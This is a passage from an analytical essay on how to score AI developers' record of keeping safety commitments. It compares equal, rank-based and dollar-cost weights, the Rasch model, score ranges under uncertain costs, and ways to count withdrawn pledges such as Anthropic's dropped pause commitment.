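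How much weight history deserves is less clear when better information is available. In *Political Institutions, Credible Commitment, and Sovereign Debt in Advanced Economies*, Breen and McMenamin (2011) suggest that a government's past may have mattered more when lenders had no newswires or business television. They find that political institutions help explain the interest rates of rich countries, few of which have recent defaults to compare. A scorer of AI developers might similarly learn more from who can overrule a release decision than from an old promise about paperwork.

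### Small acts as signs of character

In January 2009, a television programme named John Thain, former chief executive of Merrill Lynch, "Worst Person in the World". He had bought $28,000 curtains for his office with company money while cutting thousands of jobs. His pay of $83.1 million a year caused less outrage. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, use this case to introduce three experiments on why small acts can provoke so much anger. They argue that people judge what an act reveals about a person as well as the harm it does.

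They first asked 68 undergraduates to compare two men who had learned that their girlfriends were unfaithful. One man beat his girlfriend and the other beat his girlfriend's cat. The students thought that beating the woman was the more immoral act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. On a scale from 1 to 7, where scores above the midpoint of 4 meant a worse judgement of the man who beat the cat, the average was 3.04 for the act and 4.47 for character. The students also thought that beating a cat was rarer, but this didn't explain the result.

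In a repeat with 273 adults, each participant judged only one of the men, and judged either his act or his character. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher was worse, the act of beating the woman scored 80 and the act of beating the cat scored 73. But the character of the man who beat the cat scored worse, at 61, than that of the man who beat the woman, at 51.

The last experiment is closer to the question of cheap promises. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted a salary of $2 million, and the other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Depending on the version participants saw, the bonus was cash, a marble table or a marble table engraved with the candidate's portrait. The results below are average hiring preferences on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour the cheaper candidate.

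| Signing bonus | Hiring preference |
| --- | --- |
| $40,000 in cash | 0.83 |
| $40,000 marble table | −0.54 |
| $40,000 marble table with portrait | −1.04 |

On average, participants preferred to pay $960,000 more in the first year to avoid a candidate who wanted the table. They also thought the request for a table revealed more about a candidate than the request for a higher salary did. Differences in how much the requests seemed to reveal accounted for about a fifth of the effect.

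This supports the claim that a small act can reveal a lot, but not that it reveals more because it is small. The bonus was worth $40,000 in all three versions, so its size can't explain why people disliked the table. Something about the request itself must have mattered, such as the vanity or poor priorities it suggested. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be ignoring a limit it had published a week earlier, as xAI allegedly did with X2 (its limit on dishonest models). This would look contemptuous whether keeping the promise cost $1 million or $30 million.

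The experiments also measured what people infer about character, not whether those inferences are correct. They don't show that a chief executive who asks for a marble table makes worse decisions, or that a developer that skips a report is more likely to release a dangerous model.

### The Rasch model

More than fifty years ago, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed measuring people's attitudes by how much difficulty they accept to act on them. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain the modern version, which Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig introduced in 2010. For example, recycling paper is easy, cycling to work is harder, and doing without a car is harder still. People who do only the easy things probably care less about the environment than people who also do the hard ones.

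Campbell originally used a strict rule called a Guttman scale, under which anyone who does a hard thing also does every easier one. This is the threshold model again, and real people break the rule too often. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig replaced it with the Rasch model, which uses probabilities. Applied to promises, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a developer keeps a promise, θ is the developer's disposition to keep promises, and δ is the promise's difficulty. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of keeping the promise. When disposition equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A developer with a disposition of 2 keeps a promise of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time and a promise of difficulty 3 about 27% of the time.

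In this model, breaking a promise that was hard to keep is weak evidence of a bad disposition, because the difficulty can explain the breach. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, similarly suggest that the gap between the attitudes people profess and how they act may partly come from ignoring how hard the action would have been.

#### Why the plain count can be enough

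The Rasch model has a surprising consequence. Suppose every developer faces the same two promises, one with difficulty 0 and one with difficulty 3, and a particular developer keeps exactly one of them. The odds that it kept the hard one and broke the easy one, compared with the reverse, are:

e^(θ − 3) / e^(θ − 0) = e^(−3), or about 1 to 20

The disposition θ cancels out. Among developers that keep only one promise, about 5% keep the hard one, whether their disposition is good or bad. Once an observer knows that a developer kept only one promise, learning which one adds nothing about its disposition. θ cancels in the same way for any number of promises. When all developers face the same commitments, the number of promises kept contains all the information about disposition, and equal weights are exactly right.

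This is awkward for both sides, because keeping an expensive promise and breaking a cheap one can be equally strong evidence in opposite directions. In the two-type example, if reliable developers kept 40% of expensive promises instead of 60%, keeping an expensive promise would be 8-to-1 evidence for a reliable developer, and breaking a cheap one would be 8-to-1 evidence for an opportunist. Seeing a developer do both would not change an observer's estimate of which type it was.

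With the original figures, the expensive promise deserves slightly more weight. Breaking it gives evidence of 2.4 to 1 against the developer, and keeping it gives evidence of 12 to 1 in the developer's favour, a difference of a factor of 28.5. For a cheap promise, the factor is 12.7. The weights should be proportional to the logarithms of these factors, so their ratio is about 1.3 to 1. If reliable developers break 20% of cheap promises through neglect, a cheap promise reveals less, and the ratio rises to about 3.4 to 1.

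Developers often break cheap promises through accidental neglect, which is a better reason to give expensive promises more weight than the one cost-weighters usually start with. But it supports weights of roughly 3 to 1, which the rank-order centroid gives two commitments, not the 1,000 to 1 that dollar weights give.

#### When developers face different commitments

Difficulty matters much more when developers face different tests. Suppose a scorer decided the dispute over A3 (defining ASL-4 in advance) against Anthropic and the dispute over X2 in favour of xAI. Each company would have kept one promise out of two and would score 50% with equal weights. But Anthropic's two promises are in the high and low cost bands, while xAI's are in the middle and low bands.

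If the low, middle and high bands have difficulties of 0, 1.5 and 3, the best estimate of disposition for a developer that kept one of two promises is the midpoint of the two promises' difficulties. That estimate is 1.5 for Anthropic and 0.75 for xAI. The Rasch model therefore uses cost to correct for how hard a developer's tests were. A scorer comparing the four developers in the example record needs some correction like this because each faced a different set of tests.

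Researchers normally estimate the difficulties from data on many people. Kaiser and Wilson, for example, used 2,257 respondents and 44 survey items in one application. With only four developers and eight tests, a scorer has to guess the difficulties from the estimated costs. The method also requires the order of difficulty to be about the same for everyone, which Kaiser and Wilson say researchers must check in each setting. This requirement may not hold for AI companies. A three-month delay could ruin a small developer whose only product is one model, while a company with a large search business could absorb it.

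Scorers also risk circular reasoning. A scorer who calls OpenAI reliable because it held back Astra cannot then explain the delay by saying that OpenAI is reliable. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this problem by measuring an attitude with one set of behaviours and using it to predict another set. A scorer could similarly compute scores from the tests up to some date and check whether those scores predict later outcomes, although the example record is far too small for this.

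### OpenAI's mixed record

According to the critics, OpenAI kept its most expensive tested promise (O1, holding back a Critical model) and broke its cheapest (O3, publishing risk tiers). This contradicts the threshold model, because OpenAI's W would have to be both above $1 billion and at most $1 million. Anthropic's record contradicts the model in the same way if A3 counts as broken, since the company kept A2 (its limits on military use). Accepting the developers' accounts removes both contradictions but creates one for xAI, which would have kept the $30 million X2 after breaking the $1 million X1 (its deadline for a safety framework).

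In the two-type model, a reliable developer would keep the expensive promise and break the cheap one, as OpenAI did, 3% of the time, and an opportunist would do so 2% of the time. This favours "reliable" by 1.5 to 1. But because this pattern is rare for both types, the model is more likely to be missing something. If reliable developers break 20% of cheap promises through neglect, they would show the pattern 12% of the time, and the ratio in their favour would rise to 6 to 1.

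Neglect doesn't explain O3 itself especially well, because OpenAI defended its compliance once the omission became public. If OpenAI sincerely believed that the wording of its promise didn't require the tiers, it was neither neglectful nor unwilling to keep the promise, and the scorer should code O3 as kept. The cost bands could also be wrong if O1 cost OpenAI less than assumed and O3 cost it more.

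A company's record may also reflect more than one disposition. It might be willing to delay products for safety but careless about documents, perhaps because different people are responsible for each. Kaiser and Wilson tested a similar question with survey data from the 1984 US presidential election. They compared a model with a single attitude, for Ronald Reagan and against Walter Mondale, with a model that measured attitudes to the two candidates separately. The two-attitude model fitted the answers significantly better, and the correlation between the attitudes was only −0.44. But it predicted votes only slightly better, classifying 88% of voters correctly, compared with 87% for the single-attitude model and a base rate of 58%.

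A scorer might likewise find that two traits describe developers better than one does but don't predict their conduct much better. The election data are a loose comparison, though, because criticising a candidate in a survey costs almost nothing. Kaiser and Wilson present the case as an illustration, and they didn't expect its items to follow a meaningful order of cost.

### The cost-weighters' reply

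People who favour cost weights can accept most of this and answer that they want to measure what a developer does when the stakes are high, not its character. Pressure from competitors may be a good reason to blame a company less for releasing a dangerous model, but the model is just as dangerous whether or not most other companies would have done the same.

This is a good reply if the score only describes past conduct. It is weaker if people use the score for forecasts, because breaking a cheap promise can still help predict breaking an expensive one. In the two-type example, an observer who starts undecided should give a developer a 33% chance of keeping its next expensive promise. If the developer has already kept one expensive promise, the chance rises to 56%. If it has also broken a cheap promise, the chance falls to 38% with the original figures, but only to 52% if reliable developers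 break 20% of cheap promises through neglect.

Ignoring the cheap breach would therefore make the forecast 18 points too high in one case and four points too high in the other. Dollar weights of 1,000 to 1 would give the developer a score of 99.9% in both cases. Anyone who weights by cost and wants to make forecasts should list cheap breaches next to the score and say whether the developer fixed each one after somebody pointed it out.

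## How far uncertain costs move the score

The costs used in the scores so far ($1 million, $30 million and $1 billion) are guesses, and a wrong guess changes some scores much more than others. Suppose O1 (holding back Astra) and A2 (Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use) each cost $150 million instead of $1 billion. With the disputed commitments coded as broken, Anthropic's dollar-weighted score would fall from 99.9% to 99.3%, but OpenAI's would fall from 97% to 83%.

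### Why nobody knows the costs

The cost of a delay depends on what competitors do in the meantime. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra about a month before its release. At launch, the company said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). By its own account, OpenAI had not fallen behind while it waited. If Anthropic had released a better model that August, the same delay might have lost OpenAI many customers. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI already had Astra on sale by then, so it gave up only the improvement from one model to the next.

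Costs also look different before and after the event, as in A2. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a step that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented.

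Anthropic's executives then gave a federal court much larger figures, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The head of its public-sector business expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from Defense Department contracts. The chief financial officer wrote that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both were asking the court to block the designation, so they had reason to emphasise the harm.

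After that, the size of the loss depended partly on judges. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting on 27 August. But the Pentagon had used two laws, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other one by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

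A score meant to show how inclined a developer is to keep its word should be based on what Anthropic expected to lose when it refused, regardless of these rulings. If Anthropic was sure it would lose the contract and saw a 10% chance of losing another $3 billion, its expected loss was $500 million. But outsiders don't know what odds it assumed, or whether it had considered a designation at all.

Keeping a promise can also bring in customers. On 28 February, the day after the dispute, Anthropic's chatbot Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store, according to the website Lightsource. But The Standard reports that a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, and that other firms made more than 100 worried inquiries. A scorer should subtract the gains from the losses, although an app ranking is hard to convert into dollars.

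The same sum also matters less to a larger company. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The whole value of the Pentagon contract was about 14% of a quarter's revenue when Anthropic signed it, and about 1% a year later. A scorer could divide each cost by the developer's revenue at the time of the test, which could change how the commitments of a company growing this fast rank by cost. A $30 million promise due in the third quarter of 2025 would have cost Anthropic 2.1% of its quarterly revenue, while a $100 million promise due a year later would have cost it 0.6%.

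Scorers can also introduce error by inferring a commitment's cost from its outcome. Someone who sees that a developer broke a promise may conclude that it must have been costly to keep, since otherwise the developer would have kept it. The score then depends partly on that assumption, and the next calculation shows that the resulting error can be large.

### The range that a ranking allows

A scorer can often tell which of two promises was more costly without knowing by how much. Holding back Astra (O1) very probably cost OpenAI more than stronger misalignment safeguards for a coding model (O2) would have, and O2 would very probably have cost more than adding a few risk tiers to a document (O3). If a scorer knows only this order, how far can the score vary?

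Ranking the commitments from most to least costly and calculating the share kept so far after each one gives a series of running averages. As long as no commitment gets more weight than a costlier one, the score lies between the lowest and highest of these averages.

According to the critics, OpenAI kept O1 and broke O2 and O3. Its running averages are then 1/1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 100%, 50% and 33%. The cost ranking alone is therefore consistent with any score from 33% to 100%.

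The proof is short. Number the commitments from the costliest down, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0, and call the running averages A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. Let d₁ = w₁ − w₂, d₂ = w₂ − w₃ and so on, ending with dₙ = wₙ. None of these steps is negative, because the weights never rise. Each weight is the sum of the steps from its own rank down to the last, so the step dⱼ is part of the first j weights and no others. It adds j × dⱼ to the total weight, and it adds dⱼ × (k₁ + … + kⱼ), which equals j × dⱼ × Aⱼ, to the weight of the kept commitments. Therefore:

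score = (1d₁A₁ + 2d₂A₂ + … + ndₙAₙ) / (1d₁ + 2d₂ + … + ndₙ)

This is a weighted average of the running averages, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. It can equal either of these limits, because giving equal weight to the j costliest commitments and none to the rest produces a score of Aⱼ.

The result comes from decision theory. Cannon, Kmietowicz and Pearman studied choices in which a person can rank possible futures by likelihood but doesn't know their probabilities. They found the highest and lowest expected value a strategy could have. The same method works here because ranked weights behave just like ranked probabilities.

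The formula also explains why the weighting methods gave OpenAI such different scores. Equal weights give the last running average, 33%. Rank-order centroid weights give the mean of all three running averages, 61%. Dollar weights put 94% of the weight on the first running average, so the score is close to 100%.

The order has to be right, though. Suppose a scorer reasons that OpenAI must have broken O2 and O3 because they were costly, and moves O1 to the bottom of the list. The running averages become 0%, 0% and 33%, so the possible scores run from 0% to 33%, even though OpenAI's conduct hasn't changed.

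The cost bands put O3, A3, G1 and X1 together at $1 million, so their order is unknown, and the scorer should try the orders that give the highest and lowest scores. On the developers' view, X1 (xAI's late safety framework) is the only breach among the four companies' eight tested commitments. If X1 was the costliest of the four tied commitments, it comes fifth and the running average drops to 4/5. The pooled score is therefore between 80% and 100%.

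A range of 33% to 100% is too wide to be much use, but a scorer can narrow it by saying slightly more about the weights. *Preference Programming* uses the term "incomplete preference information" for cases where several sets of weights fit everything a person has said about them. Each further statement rules out some of those sets. If the scorer says that each commitment should count between two and three times as much as the next most costly one, OpenAI's score is between 57% (weights of 4, 2 and 1) and 69% (weights of 9, 3 and 1). The choice of two to three times is still a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

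### Comparing two developers

Running averages can also be enough to compare two developers without exact weights. Suppose both made the same commitments, with the same cost order. The first scores at least as high as the second under all order-respecting weights if and only if each of its running averages is at least as high as the second's corresponding one. This is because both scores use the same weights, so the gap between them is a weighted average of the gaps between the running averages.

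*Ranking with Partial Information* derives conditions of this kind for choices where the weights are only partly known, and applies them to materials for containing nuclear waste. Such methods usually produce a partial ranking, in which some pairs of options remain unranked.

The four developers in the example record made different promises, so the rule can't be used to compare them. It does work for the companies that Wang and colleagues scored on the eight White House commitments, though those scores measure only documented adherence. A commitment's score there can be a fraction, such as two indicators out of three, and the proof still holds.

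The cost order below is an assumption. Securing model weights ranks first because it requires special infrastructure and slows down a company's own researchers. Research on societal risks needs permanent teams, and companies must repeat red-teaming (attacking their own model to find its flaws) for each major release. Projects on society's greatest challenges rank in the lower half because large companies would fund many of them anyway. Reporting and information sharing mostly take staff time.

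| Commitment, costliest first | Google | Microsoft | Google's running average | Microsoft's running average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-weight security | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Research on societal risks | 100% | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 100% | 75% | 69% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 50% | 100% | 69% | 74% |
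| Public reporting | 86% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 75% | 72% | 74% |

Microsoft's running average is higher in the first two rows and the last three, and Google's is higher in rows three to five. So knowing the order of the costs isn't enough to tell which company did better. Microsoft comes first if almost all the weight goes to the costliest commitment, but Google comes first if the four costliest get equal weight and the rest get none.

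If the commitments were ranked differently by cost, Microsoft could lead Google under every set of weights consistent with that ranking. No ranking could do the same for Google, because equal weights are consistent with every ranking, and they put Microsoft ahead by 74% to 72% across the eight commitments.

In the same cost order, OpenAI's running averages are 67%, 71%, 81%, 85%, 82%, 85%, 83% and 85%. They are higher than Google's in every row, though by only four points in the second, so OpenAI scores higher than Google under all weights that respect this order. The two companies' ranges overlap, at 67% to 85% for OpenAI and 33% to 75% for Google, but Google gets 75% only with weights that give OpenAI 85%.

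OpenAI's lead over Google depends on which commitment costs the most. If research on societal risks costs more than securing model weights, some weights that follow the cost order favour Google, which scored 100% on that research to OpenAI's 75%. OpenAI leads Microsoft whatever the commitments cost, because it scored at least as high on each of the eight.

The rule also assumes that the same commitments are expensive for both companies. This is reasonable for these three, which all develop large models, but not for some of the others. Wang and colleagues point out that securing model weights makes little sense as a commitment for companies that largely don't develop models, and keeping it would cost such a company almost nothing.

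### How often each company comes first

When neither company leads under all weights, a scorer can calculate what share of the possible weights favours each. Charnetski and Soland (1979), in *Multiple‐attribute decision making with partial information*, considered a person who can rank the weights but can't give their values. They treated every set of weights that fits the ranking as equally likely. A later family of methods, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), applies a similar idea and reports how often each option takes each rank.

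With the cost order above, Microsoft scores higher than Google under 78% of the order-respecting weights, and Google scores higher under the other 22%. Their average scores are 69% and 66%, which are also their rank-order centroid scores. The same method can describe a single score. On the critics' view, 75% of the order-respecting weights give OpenAI a score above 50% in the example record.

The 78% is the share of possible weights under which Microsoft leads Google, not the probability that Microsoft keeps its promises better. It also depends on treating all the weights as equally likely, an assumption nobody has much evidence for. Someone who thinks costs should matter only slightly would focus on nearly equal weights, where Microsoft's lead is about one point. Still, reporting the share is more informative than calling the comparison undecided, and more honest than giving a single ranking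 that hides the choice of weights.

### When the dollar estimates are wrong

Dollar weights use more information than a ranking, so errors in them can do more harm. A standard way to check this comes from work on composite indicators, which combine several measures into one index, as many country rankings do. A 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre includes uncertainty and sensitivity analysis as one of ten steps in building such an index. Uncertainty analysis varies the doubtful inputs to see how much the result changes, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause the change.

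For a cost-weighted score, the scorer can do this with a simulation:

1. Decide how uncertain each cost is. A standard error of a factor of three means that the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.
2. Multiply each estimate by a random factor from a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It suits costs because it never makes them negative, and because an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.
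3. Recalculate the weights and the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the scores.

Take two promises with estimated costs of $30 million and $100 million, each with a standard error of a factor of three. The chance that the supposedly cheaper one was really the costlier is

Φ(−ln(100/30) / (√2 × ln 3)) = Φ(−0.775) ≈ 22%

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. So the scorer has the order wrong more than one time in five. If the developer kept the $100 million promise and broke the other, its dollar-weighted score is 77%, but the middle 90% of simulated scores runs from 21% to 98%.

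This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, but often they won't be. If the scorer estimated both costs from the same guess about profit per week, a guess that is too high raises both estimates by the same proportion and doesn't change their ratio. If half the variance in each error comes from a shared source like this, the chance of a reversed order falls from 22% to 14%. Scorers should therefore use the same method for all of a developer's costs where they can, even if the method is crude.

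OpenAI's score is a harder test because the cost of O1 is so unclear. The $1 billion figure could well be too high. An earlier rough calculation put the cost of delay at $38 million a week for a company of Anthropic's size in early 2026. At that rate, a four-week delay would cost about $150 million. The table shows the score with O1 at $1 billion and at $150 million. In each case, O2 is set at $30 million and O3 at $1 million, and O2 and O3 are coded as broken.

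| Estimated cost of O1 | Standard error of each cost | Score from the estimates | Middle 90% of simulated scores | Chance that O1 was cheaper than O2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | Factor of 3 | 97% | 72% to 99.7% | 1% |
| $150 million | Factor of 3 | 83% | 28% to 98% | 15% |
| $1 billion | Factor of 10 | 97% | 12% to almost 100% | 14% |

The first row looks fairly reassuring. The cost bands are about 30 times apart, so errors of a factor of three seldom change their order. The other two rows are much worse, and errors of a factor of ten aren't absurd for costs that depend on rivals, reputation and what the company would have done anyway. Readers couldn't see this uncertainty from a published score of "97%".

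Anthropic's score is far more stable, although A2's cost is at least as uncertain. The executives' figures ranged from $150 million a year to several billion dollars. But A3 (defining the ASL-4 safety level in advance) is assumed to cost only $1 million, so A2 gets at least 99% of the weight anywhere in that range. The score's stability depends on how large the errors are compared with the gaps between the costs. A scorer should put the most work into estimating the costs of commitments whose costs are close together and whose outcomes differ, because swapping the ranks of two kept promises, or of two broken ones, does not change a rank-based score.

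### Uncertain outcomes

Disputes over outcomes can matter more than any of this. If a scorer recodes O2 and O3 as kept, every one of OpenAI's running averages is 100%, and so is its score under any weights at all. The cost estimates then have no effect. This table keeps the cost order fixed and varies the coding:

| O1 | O2 | O3 | Running averages | Possible scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
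| Kept | Broken | Broken | 100%, 50%, 33% | 33% to 100% |
| Kept | Broken | Kept | 100%, 50%, 67% | 50% to 100% |
| Kept | Kept | Broken | 100%, 100%, 67% | 67% to 100% |
| Kept | Kept | Kept | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Broken | Kept | Kept | 0%, 50%, 67% | 0% to 67% |

Settling the dispute over O2 in OpenAI's favour narrows the range from 67 points to 33 and raises the score with rank-order centroid weights from 61% to 89%. Doubling the estimated cost of O2 does not change the rank-order centroid score and lowers the dollar-weighted score by less than three points. A scorer with limited time should probably investigate whether the wording of O2 covered GPT-5.3-Codex rather than whether the safeguards would have cost $30 million or $60 million.

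The last row shows how much the score depends on O1. If evidence emerged that Astra's safeguards had been inadequate when OpenAI released the model, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0% to 67%, even if it won both of its other disputes. Steeper cost weights would push the score towards 0%. Cost weights make a score less sensitive to disputes about low-cost promises by making it more sensitive to any mistake about high-cost ones.

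### What a published score should include

Anyone who publishes a cost-weighted score should also report the cost order, the range of scores that order allows, the largest commitment's share of the weight, and the results under both codings of the disputed cases. For the example record, these fit in a small table, whose last column uses rank-order centroid weights.

| Developer | Cost order, costliest first | Range, critics' view | Range, developers' view | Largest share of the weight |
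| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | O1, O2, O3 | 33% to 100% | 100% | O1, 61% |
| Anthropic | A2, A3 | 50% to 100% | 100% | A2, 75% |
| Google | G1 | 0% | 100% | G1, 100% |
| xAI | X2, X1 | 0% | 50% to 100% | X2, 75% |

A scorer who prefers dollar weights should also report the cost estimates, their standard errors and the middle 90% of the simulated scores. With dollar weights, the largest share would be about 97% or more for every developer.

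Readers also need the reasons behind the cost order, because they can't check a bare list. Stelling and colleagues set a good example in their ratings of safety frameworks by publishing the score, supporting quotes and reasoning for each of 780 company-criterion pairs. A cost-weighted score needs far fewer entries. For O1, an entry would state how long the delay lasted, how much of the delay the promise caused, what rivals were selling at the time, and which of these the scorer had to guess.

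The ranges in the table are not margins of error, and a narrow one can be misleading. Google's range has no width on either view of the dispute over G1 (new evaluations for Deep Think), yet its score is 0% on one view and 100% on the other.

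## How to count commitments that were never tested or were withdrawn

The three pledges to hold back or pause (O4, A1 and G2) are the most costly commitments in the example record, but they have not affected any score so far because their developers withdrew them. If a scorer counted both those pledges and the disputed cases as broken, OpenAI's possible scores would fall from 33–100% to 0–50%, and Anthropic's from 50–100% to 0–50%.

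### Why a commitment may have no test

Sometimes a commitment covers a situation that has not arisen. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay development as needed if it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. As long as Anthropic has close rivals, it can neither keep nor break this promise. A scorer should leave the promise out of the score and note what would trigger it.

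A conditional commitment is harder to score when the developer decides whether the condition has been met. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. This decision made little difference, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment, and Anthropic published a similar report anyway. But Anthropic also decided whether its models had reached the higher thresholds, where its old policy could have required a pause. A scorer can code such commitments as untested, but should say that the coding relies on the developer's word.

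Withdrawals differ mainly in how soon the commitment would have been tested. Changing a commitment just before it would be tested is more suspicious than changing it years ahead, even if the reasons are good. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to them. It released its first model with ASL-3 protections the same month. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the dangers at this level came mostly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from theft by a few employees.

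A developer may also have faced only a mild version of a test. OpenAI delayed Astra (O1) by about a month. If adequate safeguards had taken two more years, keeping the same promise would have required a far greater sacrifice. Anthropic's old policy has a similar gap in its record. The company admitted in October 2024 to completing one set of evaluations three days late and to a few other small lapses, but it never declared a case that called for a pause. Scorers should therefore give credit for the cost a developer faced, and treat the more demanding version of the promise as untested.

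### The pressure not to declare a threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's pause pledge, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why the old policy made it hard to declare that a model had reached a threshold. People generally understood the policy to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers once models reached the next capability levels. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years.

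Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt pressure to find that models had not crossed the lines and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive and notes that it could mislead outsiders about the risk.

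Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for an employee to admit, although it also supports the change he wanted. His view that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people who make a judgement under pressure usually think they made it fairly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that its models posed very low risk from automated research. The claim may still be true, but this conclusion weakens Anthropic's word as evidence that no test occurred.

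#### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Karnofsky defends the change partly by arguing that a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little, because some rivals would have seen it as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed the public, since failing to show that a model is safe is far from showing that it is dangerous. For example, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

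Karnofsky also wanted targets that were ambitious but achievable. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which he counts as a partial success. The next security goals were too far out of reach to motivate anyone in the same way.

Anthropic gives a related reason in the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". This somewhat supports coding A1 as withdrawn before a test, though it is the company's own account.

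However, Karnofsky also wrote that he does not believe any frontier AI company will unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, Anthropic would have broken A1 when it came due, and leaving the pledge out makes the company look better than it should. OpenAI did slow Astra six months after he wrote this, without waiting for its rivals, but that is at best a partial counterexample because the delay was short and OpenAI was also responding to a security incident.

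### Five ways to count an untested commitment

The table applies five rules to O4 and A1, each ranked as its developer's costliest commitment. It codes the disputed cases as broken and gives the range of scores that the cost order allows.

| Rule for O4 and A1 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out | 33% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Count as kept | 50% to 100% | 67% to 100% |
| Count as broken | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
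| Report both extremes | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Estimate from the tested record | 35% to 70% | 50% to 75% |

These come from the same running averages as before. For instance, if O4 counts as broken, OpenAI has broken its costliest commitment, kept the second and broken the last two, so its running averages are 0%, 50%, 33% and 25%.

**Leaving them out** is consistent with the definition of the score, because nobody observed the developer keeping or breaking these commitments. But a developer can then protect its score by withdrawing commitments it expects to break. Suppose a developer has made two commitments, has kept the one ranked lower in cost, and is about to break the other. With rank-order centroid weights, it would score 25% if it broke the second commitment and 100% if it withdrew that commitment first.

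Counting untested or withdrawn commitments as kept is the hardest rule to defend. A developer could promise not to build ten dangerous things it never planned to build, and get full marks for all ten. The rule is even stranger for withdrawn pledges, because it credits a company with keeping a promise it no longer makes.

**Counting them as broken** removes the reward for withdrawing promises, but it punishes developers for making them. If a scorer sided with the developers in every dispute but counted O4 and A1 as broken, xAI would score 75%, OpenAI 48% and Anthropic 39% under rank-order centroid weights. xAI would come out ahead largely because the record contains no pause pledge from it. The rule also makes no sense for promises still in force. If a company has promised to announce any theft of its model weights and nobody has stolen them, it has not broken its promise.

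**Reporting both extremes** avoids guessing what the developer would have done, but with such a small record, the range is too wide to be useful. It would work better for a developer with many tested commitments and only one or two withdrawals of ordinary cost.

**Estimating from the tested record** scores an untested or withdrawn commitment at the developer's usual rate of keeping promises. According to the critics, OpenAI kept one of three and Anthropic one of two. Adding one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one, a standard correction for small samples, gives estimates of 40% for O4 and 50% for A1. These scores are moderate but probably too high, because the tested commitments were less demanding than the withdrawn ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI changed the withdrawn ones partly because of what rivals might do. Readers could also wrongly assume that these scores rest on more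 evidence than the others.

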